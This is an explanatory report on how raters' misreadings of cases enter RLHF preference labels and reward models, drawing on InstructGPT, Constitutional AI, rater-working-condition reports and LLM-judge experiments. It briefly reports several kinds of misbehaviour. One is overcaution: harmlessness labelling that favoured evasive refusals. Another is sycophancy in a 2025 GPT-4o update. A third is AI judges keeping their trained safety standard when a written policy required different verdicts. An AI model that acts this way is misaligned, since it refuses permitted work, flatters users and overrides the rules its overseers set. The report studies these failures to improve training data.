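# How raters' misreadings of scenarios enter preference data and reward models

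## What a preference label records and what counts as misreading

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Chatbot developers use it because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The choice goes into a dataset as a preference label, which records that one response is better than another in a particular case. The rater who makes the choice may be a person or another AI model. Training treats the label as evidence of what the rater prefers in that case, which works only if the rater understood the case. Sometimes the rater misunderstood it, and the resulting label looks like any other even though it reflects a judgment of a different case from the one in the dataset.

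The case is everything the rater has to judge from: the system message (a developer's standing instructions to the model), the conversation, any stated facts and the candidate responses. Suppose the system message says that the users are hospital nurses, and a user asks which two common medicines are dangerous together. Response A names a pair and explains the interaction. Response B declines and offers a crisis line number. To a rater who has read the system message, this is a routine professional question and A looks better. A rater who skips the system message takes the user for someone at risk of suicide and prefers B.

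### From a verdict to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example of how such verdicts shape a model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and first trained the language model GPT-3 on answers the contractors had written. The contractors then ranked sets of model responses from best to worst. These rankings, covering about 33,000 prompts, were used to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. In the last step, the language model being trained, known as the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how far the policy can exploit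 flaws in the scores. No person rates anything in this step, so the raters' verdicts, sound or not, reach the policy only through the reward model.

Each contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time, which gives 6 pairwise comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. All the comparisons in a ranking depend on one person's reading of the prompt, so a contractor who misread it could make the same mistake in all of them.

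Other developers collect verdicts on a graded scale. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before they train the reward model. A rater who leaned slightly towards B and one who was certain of B then produce the same label. The label is also relative, since the "chosen" response is only the better of the two and both may be bad.

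The rater can itself be a model, and its verdicts are then called AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes an influential version. The researchers wrote 16 principles for the AI rater to apply, which together they called a constitution. For each comparison, they gave a language model the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers then computed the probability the model assigned to each letter as its answer, rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one, and used them as the label, which could therefore be "B, 70 percent" rather than the simple "B" a person would give.

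As before, the labels train a reward model (Anthropic's term is preference model), which then trains the policy. The first system used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model-made comparisons for harmlessness. When the AI rater reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 100 percent, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent. This also caps the weight of any single verdict, including a mistaken one. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), applied the procedure to other behavioural traits.

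AI feedback has since taken over much of this work. In *Lecture 7* of a course built on the textbook, Lambert attributes the rise of model-generated training data to lower cost, faster experiments, and models becoming capable enough at about the level of GPT-4. He notes that the split between human and AI raters for the newest models is not public.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn verdicts into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them start from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that people have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches:

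P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) with e ≈ 2.718, converts any number t into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. At a margin of 0 the raters split evenly, at 2 about 88 percent pick A, and at −2 about 12 percent do. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the margin, so the data can determine the scores only up to an added constant.

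The quality of a response depends on what it replies to, so the full notation is r(x, A), where x stands for everything in the case except the responses. Each label enters training as a triplet of x, the preferred response and the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model with a penalty of −log σ(margin) for each triplet, where the margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. If the model already scores A higher than B by 2, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater prefers A and 2.13 when the rater prefers B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty.

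Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this procedure brings the model's probabilities as close to the proportions in the data as the formula allows. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If 88 of 100 labels on a pair favour A, the best-fitting margin is about 2. The proof doesn't depend on why the raters chose as they did, so the twelve labels for B affect the margin equally whether they come from considered judgment or from twelve people who skipped the system message.

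Treating those proportions as a measure of quality requires further assumptions, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that each response has one fixed value given the prompt, and that each rater perceives this value with a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. The formula follows if the difference between a rater's biases towards the two responses is drawn at random from a particular bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero and the same for every prompt and pair of responses.

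This derivation assumes that every rater judges the same x, so it cannot represent a rater who judged x′, the nurse's question without the system message. Such a misreading does not fit the personal bias term, because raters who overlook the same system message all shift towards B, and only in cases where the message matters. Their errors therefore neither centre on zero nor have the same distribution across prompts. Their labels are evidence about r(x′, A) − r(x′, B), but the dataset records them under x, which shifts the fitted margin towards B.

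A second rater seldom judges the same comparison, so the first rater's label usually goes unchallenged. Sun and colleagues contrast reward-model datasets, in which a response is typically compared once with a single other response, with the public "arena" rankings of chatbots, in which 130 models averaged more than 26,000 match-ups each.

### What counts as misreading

A misreading is a false belief about the facts of a case that the rater could have corrected from the supplied material. For an AI rater, "belief" is shorthand for giving a verdict that would fit the case only if some fact stated in the text were different.

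Misreading, measured against the material the rater was given, is narrower than the everyday notion of misunderstanding. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between the meaning a speaker meant to convey and the meaning a listener reconstructed. Applying that definition to preference data would require knowing what the user had in mind, which is usually not possible. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, and acknowledged that the contractors could get it wrong because they were not the users. A contractor who read every word and still guessed wrongly has misunderstood the user in Abbaschian's sense but has not misread the case. Measuring against the supplied material is more practical because a third party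 can check it.

Abbaschian also counts a divergence only when it is large enough to change what the listener does or concludes. The definition of misreading has no such threshold, so a rater who takes the nurses for hospital pharmacists has misread the case, even though they will very likely still choose A. The misreading rate m, the share of judgments that rest on a misreading, is therefore an upper bound on the share of labels that misreading makes wrong, which may be much lower.

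Five other things can put the same label "B" on the hospital case, or on a close variant of it.

| Cause | How the rater arrives at "B" | Could the rater have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Skips the system message and takes the nurse for a person at risk | Yes, by reading it |
| Slip | Understands the case, prefers A, clicks the button for B | Yes, by checking the entry |
| Different reading of the criterion | Knows the user is a nurse, but takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, and finds B the more caring reply | Only if the instructions defined the word |
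| Difference of values | Knows the user is a nurse and grants that A is more useful, but holds that even a slight chance of aiding a suicide outweighs the benefit | There is no error to avoid |
| Ambiguous case | Reads a system message which states that both nurses and patients use the service, and takes this user for a patient at risk | Not the ambiguity itself, though a rater can skip or flag the case where the interface allows it |
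| Information never shown | Sees only the question and the two responses, because the rating page leaves out the system message | No |

Raters who prefer B to A in the same conversation produce identical dataset entries, whether or not they misread it. Collecting more entries does not necessarily help to tell these cases apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that when different kinds of raters supply only pairwise choices, no finite dataset can reveal the mixture of preferences behind those choices. The proof concerns raters who want different things, but people who habitually skip system messages would form another such kind.

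Raters would take back a label that came from either a slip or a misreading, but they would need to see different things first. A rater who slipped will correct the "B" on seeing it recorded. A rater who misread will confirm the "B" and change it only after seeing the line about nurses. The two errors can be hard to tell apart in finished data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 44 instances in which one person had rated an identical exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In one of them, the model had merely repeated the user's prompt, and the rater gave this response 47 points on one occasion and 1 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the 47 to careless reading. That would make it a misreading, since the response is part of the case, but a slip of the hand on the scale would have left the same number.

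The same work gives the standard example of a shifting criterion. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may apply their own meaning consistently for months, so asking a rater the same question twice doesn't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from a difference in values because the remedies differ: developers should rewrite a question that raters interpret differently, whereas differences in values may call for models that adapt to different users.

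Sometimes the wording of the task is almost enough on its own to make a rater choose B. *Constitutional AI* reports that Anthropic had earlier asked its raters simply to choose the more harmless response, and that this probably produced a good deal of data favouring evasive replies. A rater following that instruction could know that the user is a nurse and still choose B, since a refusal harms nobody. Priorities can also change within a project. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same careful person could correctly give opposite labels to the same pair. A rater who ignores a definition in the instructions makes an avoidable error, but it is an error about the task, and the rater can still understand the facts of the case.

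Preference data are meant to capture differences in raters' values. These differences fit Abbaschian's description of disagreement, in which the listener understands the message correctly and then rejects it. If a rater chooses "B" for this reason, deleting the label as a mistake would remove a real opinion from the data.

Ambiguity, by contrast, is a property of the message, so two raters can resolve it in opposite ways without either believing something the text contradicts. Annotators marked about 8 percent of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The ties were then dropped before training, so a contractor who could not decide between two responses influenced the margin between them by guessing but not by recording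 a tie.

The case in the table's last row is the easiest to mistake for misreading, because in both the rater wrongly believes that the user is a stranger at risk. They differ in who could have prevented the error. When the rating page omits the system message, the rater has judged correctly from what was on the screen, and the fault lies with whoever designed the page. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a broader term, hidden context, for anything that influences a label but is not part of the reward model's input. Its examples include facts available to the rater but not to the reward model, such as the day of the week. The omitted system message is the opposite case, since the reward model receives it and the rater does not. Misreading is not among the paper's examples, but it fits the definition because the rater's mistaken belief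 about the user influences the label and the dataset has no field for that belief.

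## Why human raters misread the case in front of them

A rater can go wrong at any point between opening a task and choosing a response. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes the steps OpenAI's contractors follow when they review real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user is asking for, and then rate and critique several responses. The summary records how the rater understood the case, which is lost if a dataset keeps only the preference label. If a contractor summarised the nurse's question as "a person in crisis asks which pills to take", a reviewer could see why they preferred the crisis line.

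These stages leave out some of the work raters do. Raters have to understand the instructions before they open any prompt, and fill in whatever the case leaves unsaid as they read it.

### Reading the instructions

Researchers dealt with many of these problems earlier, when they hired people to label abusive comments on social media. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature on why raters disagree about whether a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. It sorts the reasons into differences between raters, difficulties in the comments, unclear task descriptions, and chance, but doesn't estimate how common each one is. Most of these causes also apply to preference raters, although they compare pairs of responses and toxicity raters judge single comments.

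Zhang and colleagues distinguish disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that remains however much they learn. Misreading produces the first kind, but so do errors by raters who never received the context they needed. A drop in disagreement after a project adds information therefore doesn't show that raters had misread the case.

The survey calls the instructions and form that raters fill in a template. Raters misunderstand templates that lack explanations and examples, and they often can't ask whoever set the task questions while they work. Some templates list the permitted labels without defining them, so each rater has to invent a definition.

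Such mistakes about the task lead raters to misread the case when the instructions explain which parts of the page belong to it. Suppose the hospital's system message appears in a grey box above the conversation, and the instructions say that the box describes the users. A rater who mistakes the box for sample text will ignore it and misjudge who is asking about the medicines.

Raters may misapply criteria even when they have explicit instructions. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check model responses for ten types of error, including factual mistakes and self-contradiction, and told them to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, regardless of the request. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes included a response that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored it below the response beside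 it over 97 percent of the time, so they had evidently noticed that it didn't fit. But they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradiction in the misplaced responses, although neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of overall quality and then find errors to match it.

### Reading the case

Raters may have a lot to read. Contractors on Project Lily may receive an entire conversation, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier chats above it. Zhang and colleagues describe "buried toxicity", a short abusive passage in a long comment, which raters miss because they read quickly, even though the writer hasn't tried to hide it. Raters can miss a fact in a system message in the same way, for example if a line about nurses comes after forty lines about formatting.

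Raters who want to finish sooner also look for trigger words. They mark a comment as toxic because it contains a swear word, and miss an insult that contains none. Zhang and colleagues describe an automatic classifier that made the same errors, flagging "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud." and letting through "She looks like a horse". They suggest that classifiers may have learned these errors partly from the labels of raters who matched keywords. In a preference task, a rater who sees medicines and danger in one sentence could choose the crisis-line response before finishing the sentence.

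Keyword matching works especially badly when the words don't express the speaker's own view. People often quote abuse to criticise it, and the survey cites research in which raters wrongly labelled many such comments hateful. Some raters do this knowingly, because they believe a slur is toxic whoever repeats it. Fiction causes a similar problem in chatbot conversations. If a user says in their first message that they are writing a crime novel and asks for the poisoner's confession twenty messages later, a rater who reads only the last message may think the user is a poisoner.

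Errors involving irony and dialect are harder to classify, because the text may contain nothing that would correct the rater's misunderstanding. According to Zhang and colleagues, some raters from outside the United States register as American to get better-paid work, then misunderstand local terms. Rereading the comment wouldn't help a rater who doesn't know the expression, so this report treats that error as a lack of knowledge rather than a misreading. A rater who knows the expression but skims past it has misread the comment. Recruiters can prevent the first kind of error, but only the rater, or a page that slows the rater down, can prevent the second.

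Raters who lack subject knowledge may understand some parts of a case but not others. A rater who knows no pharmacology can still learn from the system message that the user is a nurse, but can't tell whether response A names the right pair of medicines. In December 2024 Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* relayed a TechCrunch report on GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters for Google's Gemini models. Its raters could previously skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. New rules required them to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", to rate the parts they understood, and to add a note saying they lacked the relevant knowledge.

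Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms". If so, a poorly informed rating may distort Google's measurements of Gemini without affecting its training. Where ratings do become training labels, the note protects the data only if someone reads it. Raters who rate only "the parts you understand" also judge just part of the case, but their rating is recorded for all of it. For example, a rater who can follow the tone of two responses but not their proofs may pick the friendlier one, which is then labeled the better response.

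### Filling the gaps

Most cases leave something out, and raters fill the gap with an assumption they may not notice making. Zhang and colleagues list differences in these assumptions among the causes of disagreement. For example, a rater who imagines that a harsh comment answers an even harsher one may let it pass, while another reads it as an unprovoked attack. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) argues that further context could reverse the verdict in many preference comparisons, perhaps most. It links this ambiguity to rates of agreement between human raters as low as about 65 percent, when chance agreement would be 50 percent.

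In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (2020), Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested how context affects raters' judgments of comments from Wikipedia discussions. Some raters saw only the comment, while others also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment. In one experiment, about 5 percent of the comments received the opposite label when raters lacked the context. The context made some comments look worse and others more innocent. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which additional context changed people's judgments of most comments.

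The researchers withheld the context in these experiments, so the raters hadn't misread anything. But a rater who skips the preceding comment is in much the same position as one who never received it, so the experiments give an idea of how often skipping would matter, which evidently depends on the material. A rater who always ignored context would still get most labels right where context changes 5 percent of them, but would get most wrong where it changes the majority. Neither figure can be applied directly to chatbot conversations.

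*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) makes the comparison using vague questions put to chatbots, a setting closer to preference data. In the condition with the least context, a model judge sees only the question and two responses, and answers "Response 1", "Response 2" or "Tie". In other conditions, it also sees details about what the user wants. Adding these details could reverse which of two models ranked higher.

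Sometimes the developer creates the gap. OpenAI told Cox that it uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information from conversations before contractors see them. In its description of the model, the company warns that the filter can remove too much or too little when it has limited context. If it deleted the name of the ward from the nurse's question, the rater would have to guess where the user worked.

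### Comparing the responses

Even a rater who understands the request can be misled by how a response is written. Hosking and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to the models' input that the raters never saw. One instruction was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another was to sound cautious and uncertain, and two more varied how complex the language was. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the responses, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. The experiment collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 responses.

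Changing a model's tone might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

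The researchers' own checks are a reasonable basis for comparison but not a neutral one, since the researchers knew what they were testing. The overall scores fit the same pattern. Perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation alone can't show whether assertiveness raises perceived quality, because better responses might also sound more assertive.

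A rater who believes a confidently worded falsehood has misjudged the response without misreading the case. Suppose response A in the hospital case wrongly says that two medicines are unsafe together. The rater knows that the user is a nurse, reads every word of A, and believes it. Nothing in the system message or the conversation contradicts A, so rereading them wouldn't expose the error, but checking a reference book would. This rater would rightly pass a comprehension check on the case.

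One type of error in the experiment does fit the definition of misreading. Hosking and colleagues use "inconsistency" for a response that misstates something in the request, such as a summary that changes a fact from the article. The rater has both texts and could find the error by comparing them. Crowdworkers missed these errors too, and missed more of them when the response was assertive. Confident wording may therefore discourage raters from checking a response against the text they were given, as well as from checking its facts elsewhere.

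### Time, training and outside help

Many raters say they have little time to check answers. Raters who worked on Google's AI products through contractors told the *Guardian* in 2025 that they had to finish each task within ten minutes. Raters had made similar complaints about their work on Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* quotes guidelines that in some instances had raters judge Bard's answers from "current knowledge or quick web search", without a rigorous fact check. One training example concerned the dosage of lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, so a rater could follow such guidelines exactly and still accept a wrong dose.

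*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, suggests that the problem extends beyond Google's chatbots. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 longer interviews. Of those surveyed, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of the workers given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30 percent said they were paid for time spent waiting for tasks.

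The survey covers several kinds of data work, including rating search results, and its organisers campaign for better conditions. It records how workers felt about their time limits but doesn't measure their errors. Still, a worker with too little time has a reason to skip the system message, and one without training may not know that it matters.

Some raters use AI to do their work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Another said that people used AI "all the time" and that dismissal was common, but the report includes no count, and some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. If a contractor lets a chatbot make the judgment, the chatbot's misreadings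 are recorded as human judgments.

Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. Under their instructions, they must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI detection software, which is considered unreliable. Speed alone is ambiguous, since a person who skims the case also finishes early.

Cox also spoke to someone who had trained models for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage. This contractor either ignored the responses and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The random choices favour neither response, while the deliberate ones are false reports by a rater who may have understood the case. A developer could easily attribute both kinds of label to confusion.

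All these accounts describe conditions that make misreading more likely, but none reports how often it happens. Measuring that would require comparing raters' understanding of the cases with the cases themselves. A rate from one project might not hold for another, because ten minutes is plenty of time to read a one-line question but far too little for a fifty-page contract.

### Strain and the rater-state hypothesis

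Working conditions might also change what raters prefer, even when they read the case correctly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained psychological strain come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone practical advice. For example, if a user writes that their father has died and asks how to close his bank account, a strained rater who understands the request might still prefer three paragraphs of sympathy to a short condolence followed by the steps.

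The proposal includes a simple model of how such a shift enters the data. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers a given response, f the share of labels that come from strained raters, and δ the change in probability that strain causes. The overall probability is then

p = p₀ + fδ

If strained raters supply 20 percent of the labels and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a response, a response that would have won half the time wins 53 percent of the time. A reward model that fitted this pair exactly would raise the response's margin over the alternative by about 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the share of labels that come from strained raters or the size of the effect.

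More labels don't remove the shift if the new raters work under the same conditions. They may also add less information than the same number of independent labels would. For raters in equal groups of n, whose judgments within a group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate but doesn't enlarge it.

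The hypothesis overlaps with misreading on attention, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk include in their definition of a rater's state. An exhausted rater who stops reading system messages will misread cases. But their predictions concern emotional preferences. The most direct one is that raters should prefer validating responses more strongly the more distressing material they have seen. Testing it requires rating histories that only developers and their contractors hold.

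The remaining four predictions concern models' behaviour, which outsiders can examine. For example, if strain has shaped a model, its heavy validation should appear when users are distressed and largely disappear when they ask neutral questions. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests, and borderline cases where a model might either refuse or offer support. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. The auditors measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and how many validating sentences accompany each piece of practical advice.

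Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable and whether they distinguish distressed prompts from neutral ones. It could not show that strained raters caused any difference it found, partly because the stages also differ in their data and training methods, and partly because OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used at one stage. A controlled experiment could better test whether strain is the cause by comparing the same kinds of judgment under neutral and stressful conditions, although deliberately distressing raters would require ethical review. Most of the existing evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, and it is unknown how similar the experience of people who rank chatbot responses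 is.

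## How AI raters misread cases and written principles

AI raters can misread a case and give a verdict that would suit a different one, even though they don't get tired or work to a ten-minute limit. They can also misread the written principle they have to apply. Most papers on the subject call an AI rater a judge.

### From a case and a principle to a label

In the 2022 method from *Constitutional AI*, the label comes from the probabilities the rater assigns to the letters (A) and (B), which stand for the two responses. Suppose the rater gives "B" a probability of 0.54 and "A" 0.36, with the other 0.10 on invalid answers. The program rescales the first two to sum to 1, which makes them 0.60 and 0.40, and stores "B, 60 percent" as the label. A reward model that fitted this label exactly would score B above A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

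An AI rater's label, like a human rater's, doesn't show what caused it. On the nurse's question about dangerous medicines, the AI rater might have misread the case. It might instead have treated the user as a nurse but applied the principle "choose the less harmful response" as if any information about drug interactions were harmful. Or it might have favoured A, and a bug might have swapped the letters before the program saved them.

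The 2022 method also used written principles at an earlier stage. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers in light of a principle, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites. A misreading at that stage enters the training data through a rewritten answer rather than a preference label.

Other developers ask the rater for scores. For UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, GPT-4 rated each response separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique of the response and gave it an overall score. Developers who use the dataset turn the scores into preference labels by treating a high-scoring response as "chosen" and a lower-scoring one as "rejected". The dataset includes the critiques, so a reader can check whether the rater understood the case, which isn't possible when the only record is a pair of letter probabilities.

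The documents that raters apply have grown since 2022. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) identified three documents as behavioural specifications. They divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements, Anthropic's constitution into 49, and the rules for Google's Sparrow chatbot into 23. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) described OpenAI's Model Spec as the only detailed specification then public, and added that language models provide much of the training signal for following such documents.

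Developers disclose less about the raters. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, and OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted its feedback signals. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the company said little more about its evaluations of behaviour until much later. Outsiders can infer that OpenAI combines several signals, but they can't tell which come from AI raters or how often those raters misread a case. The evidence on misreading therefore comes mostly from experiments in which researchers give models cases that people have already labelled.

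*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to assess medical text. In studies that compared the models with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied considerably by task. But a rater can agree with experts without using everything in the prompt. For example, if most users who ask about dangerous combinations of medicines are at risk, a rater that ignores every system message will still be right most of the time.

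### Understanding the case and applying the policy

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, set out to test what agreement figures miss. They split a verdict into two steps:

f(x | s) = g(h(x), s)

Here x is the user's prompt and s is the safety policy. The rater first works out what the prompt is about and how serious it is (step h), then applies the policy to that reading and answers "safe" or "unsafe" (step g). The paper's example is the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against". It falls under violence and hate, but it is neutral information, so its severity is low and the policy counts it as safe. A rater could misread the case by taking the sentence for an endorsement of discrimination. It could also read the sentence correctly but ignore the part of the policy about severity, which would be an error in applying the policy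 rather than a misreading of the case.

The team tested 13 raters, including general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety checks. To test the first step, they used 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, around when the raters' training data ended. The prompts were ambiguous to anyone who didn't know the new term. Each rater judged them without help, then with a short explanation of the term, and then with an explanation from a different prompt.

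The correct explanations raised the raters' F1 score by an average of 0.06, or about 10 percent. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of prompts marked unsafe that really are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts the rater catches. One model, GPT-OSS, gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations. Irrelevant explanations did no notable harm. A rater that misjudges an unexplained term lacks knowledge rather than misreading the prompt, so the gain measures how much of that missing knowledge the explanations supplied. A rater would be misreading if its verdict still fit the wrong sense of a word after the prompt had defined it.

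Explanations of regional terms brought no consistent benefit on a second set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Alloula and colleagues think most of the raters could already interpret the terms. Raters kept their original verdict on more than 70 percent of these prompts, with relevant and irrelevant explanations alike. The explanations never changed the correct answer, so a rater that was already right should have kept its verdict.

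Raters changed their verdicts more often on prompts made of words that are rare in large collections of web text, which served as a proxy for the models' training data. This fits earlier research cited by the team, which found that models tend to ignore supplied information when it contradicts something they learned in training, especially on topics where they are confident. An AI rater may therefore be most likely to misread a case that looks familiar but contains one unusual fact. The nurse's question would be such a case, because questions about dangerous combinations of medicines are common in discussions of self-harm and the line about nurses is the unusual fact.

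Alloula and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested raters on ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark in which the verdict depends on context supplied with the case. The best rater, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55 percent accuracy. Guessing would score 50 percent if each two-way choice is scored once, but only 25 percent if the rater has to pick the better response in both orders. The model also dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to the best raters of late 2026. In a study by In and colleagues (2025), common safety raters received a profile of the user and had to judge whether a response was safe for that person. They very often passed responses that were unsafe for the user described. This is the reverse of the nurse's case, because the fact about the user calls for more caution instead of less.

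To test the second step, Alloula and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed the policy. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a listed topic was unsafe, even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" On the multilingual prompts, the new policies required changing more than 15 percent of verdicts, but the raters changed about 5 percent on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

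Accuracy under the standard policy barely changed when the researchers removed the policy from the prompt. The raters were evidently applying a standard they had learned in training, which happened to match the written one. A developer who checked agreement with human labels under the standard policy would have concluded that the raters were following it.

Two controls suggest that the raters understood the altered policies. In the first, the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, and most raters classified every sports example correctly. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya did worse when the same policy required them to pass material that is unsafe by ordinary standards, getting between 15 and 45 percent of those samples wrong. The second control renamed the answers "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety, but otherwise kept the wording of the altered policies.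 The raters then changed their verdicts more than twice as often.

Renaming the answers adds no information about the prompt, so a rater that had misread the prompt would have no reason to do better. Much of the original failure must therefore lie in the second step. The raters still made fewer changes than required, so they may also have misread some of the prompts or policies. Raters were less rigid in work the paper cites by Weng and colleagues (2026), where some of the four raters adapted when a safety definition changed from strict to lenient.

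All these experiments used safe-or-unsafe verdicts on single prompts, so their percentages don't transfer to comparisons between two responses. But the same problem could easily affect AI feedback. Suppose the hospital's developer adds a principle that raters should treat questions about medicines from clinical staff as routine. A rater with strong safety training may recognize that the user is a nurse, read the principle and still prefer the response that gives a crisis line. Making the information about nurses more prominent wouldn't help, because the rater already has that fact right.

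### Correct signals behind wrong verdicts

With open-weight models, researchers can look inside the rater for traces of understanding. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 such models. They ran 50 raters on the adversarial pairs in the LLMBar benchmark, in which the response that looks better on the surface is the worse one. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any habit of favouring the first response. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the benchmark's easy pairs, the median rater scored 89 percent.

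The researchers then trained a probe for each rater, leaving the rater unchanged. Each probe was a small classifier that used the rater's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt, to predict which response people had preferred. The best probes matched the human labels 84.6 percent of the time.

Much of that success could come from length. The worse response in these pairs is usually the longer one, so a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 79.9 percent of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, such as formatting, and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probes were right 68.4 percent of the time and the raters' own verdicts 48.2 percent. So the activations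 contain information about which response is better beyond the measured surface features, and the raters' verdicts often don't reflect it.

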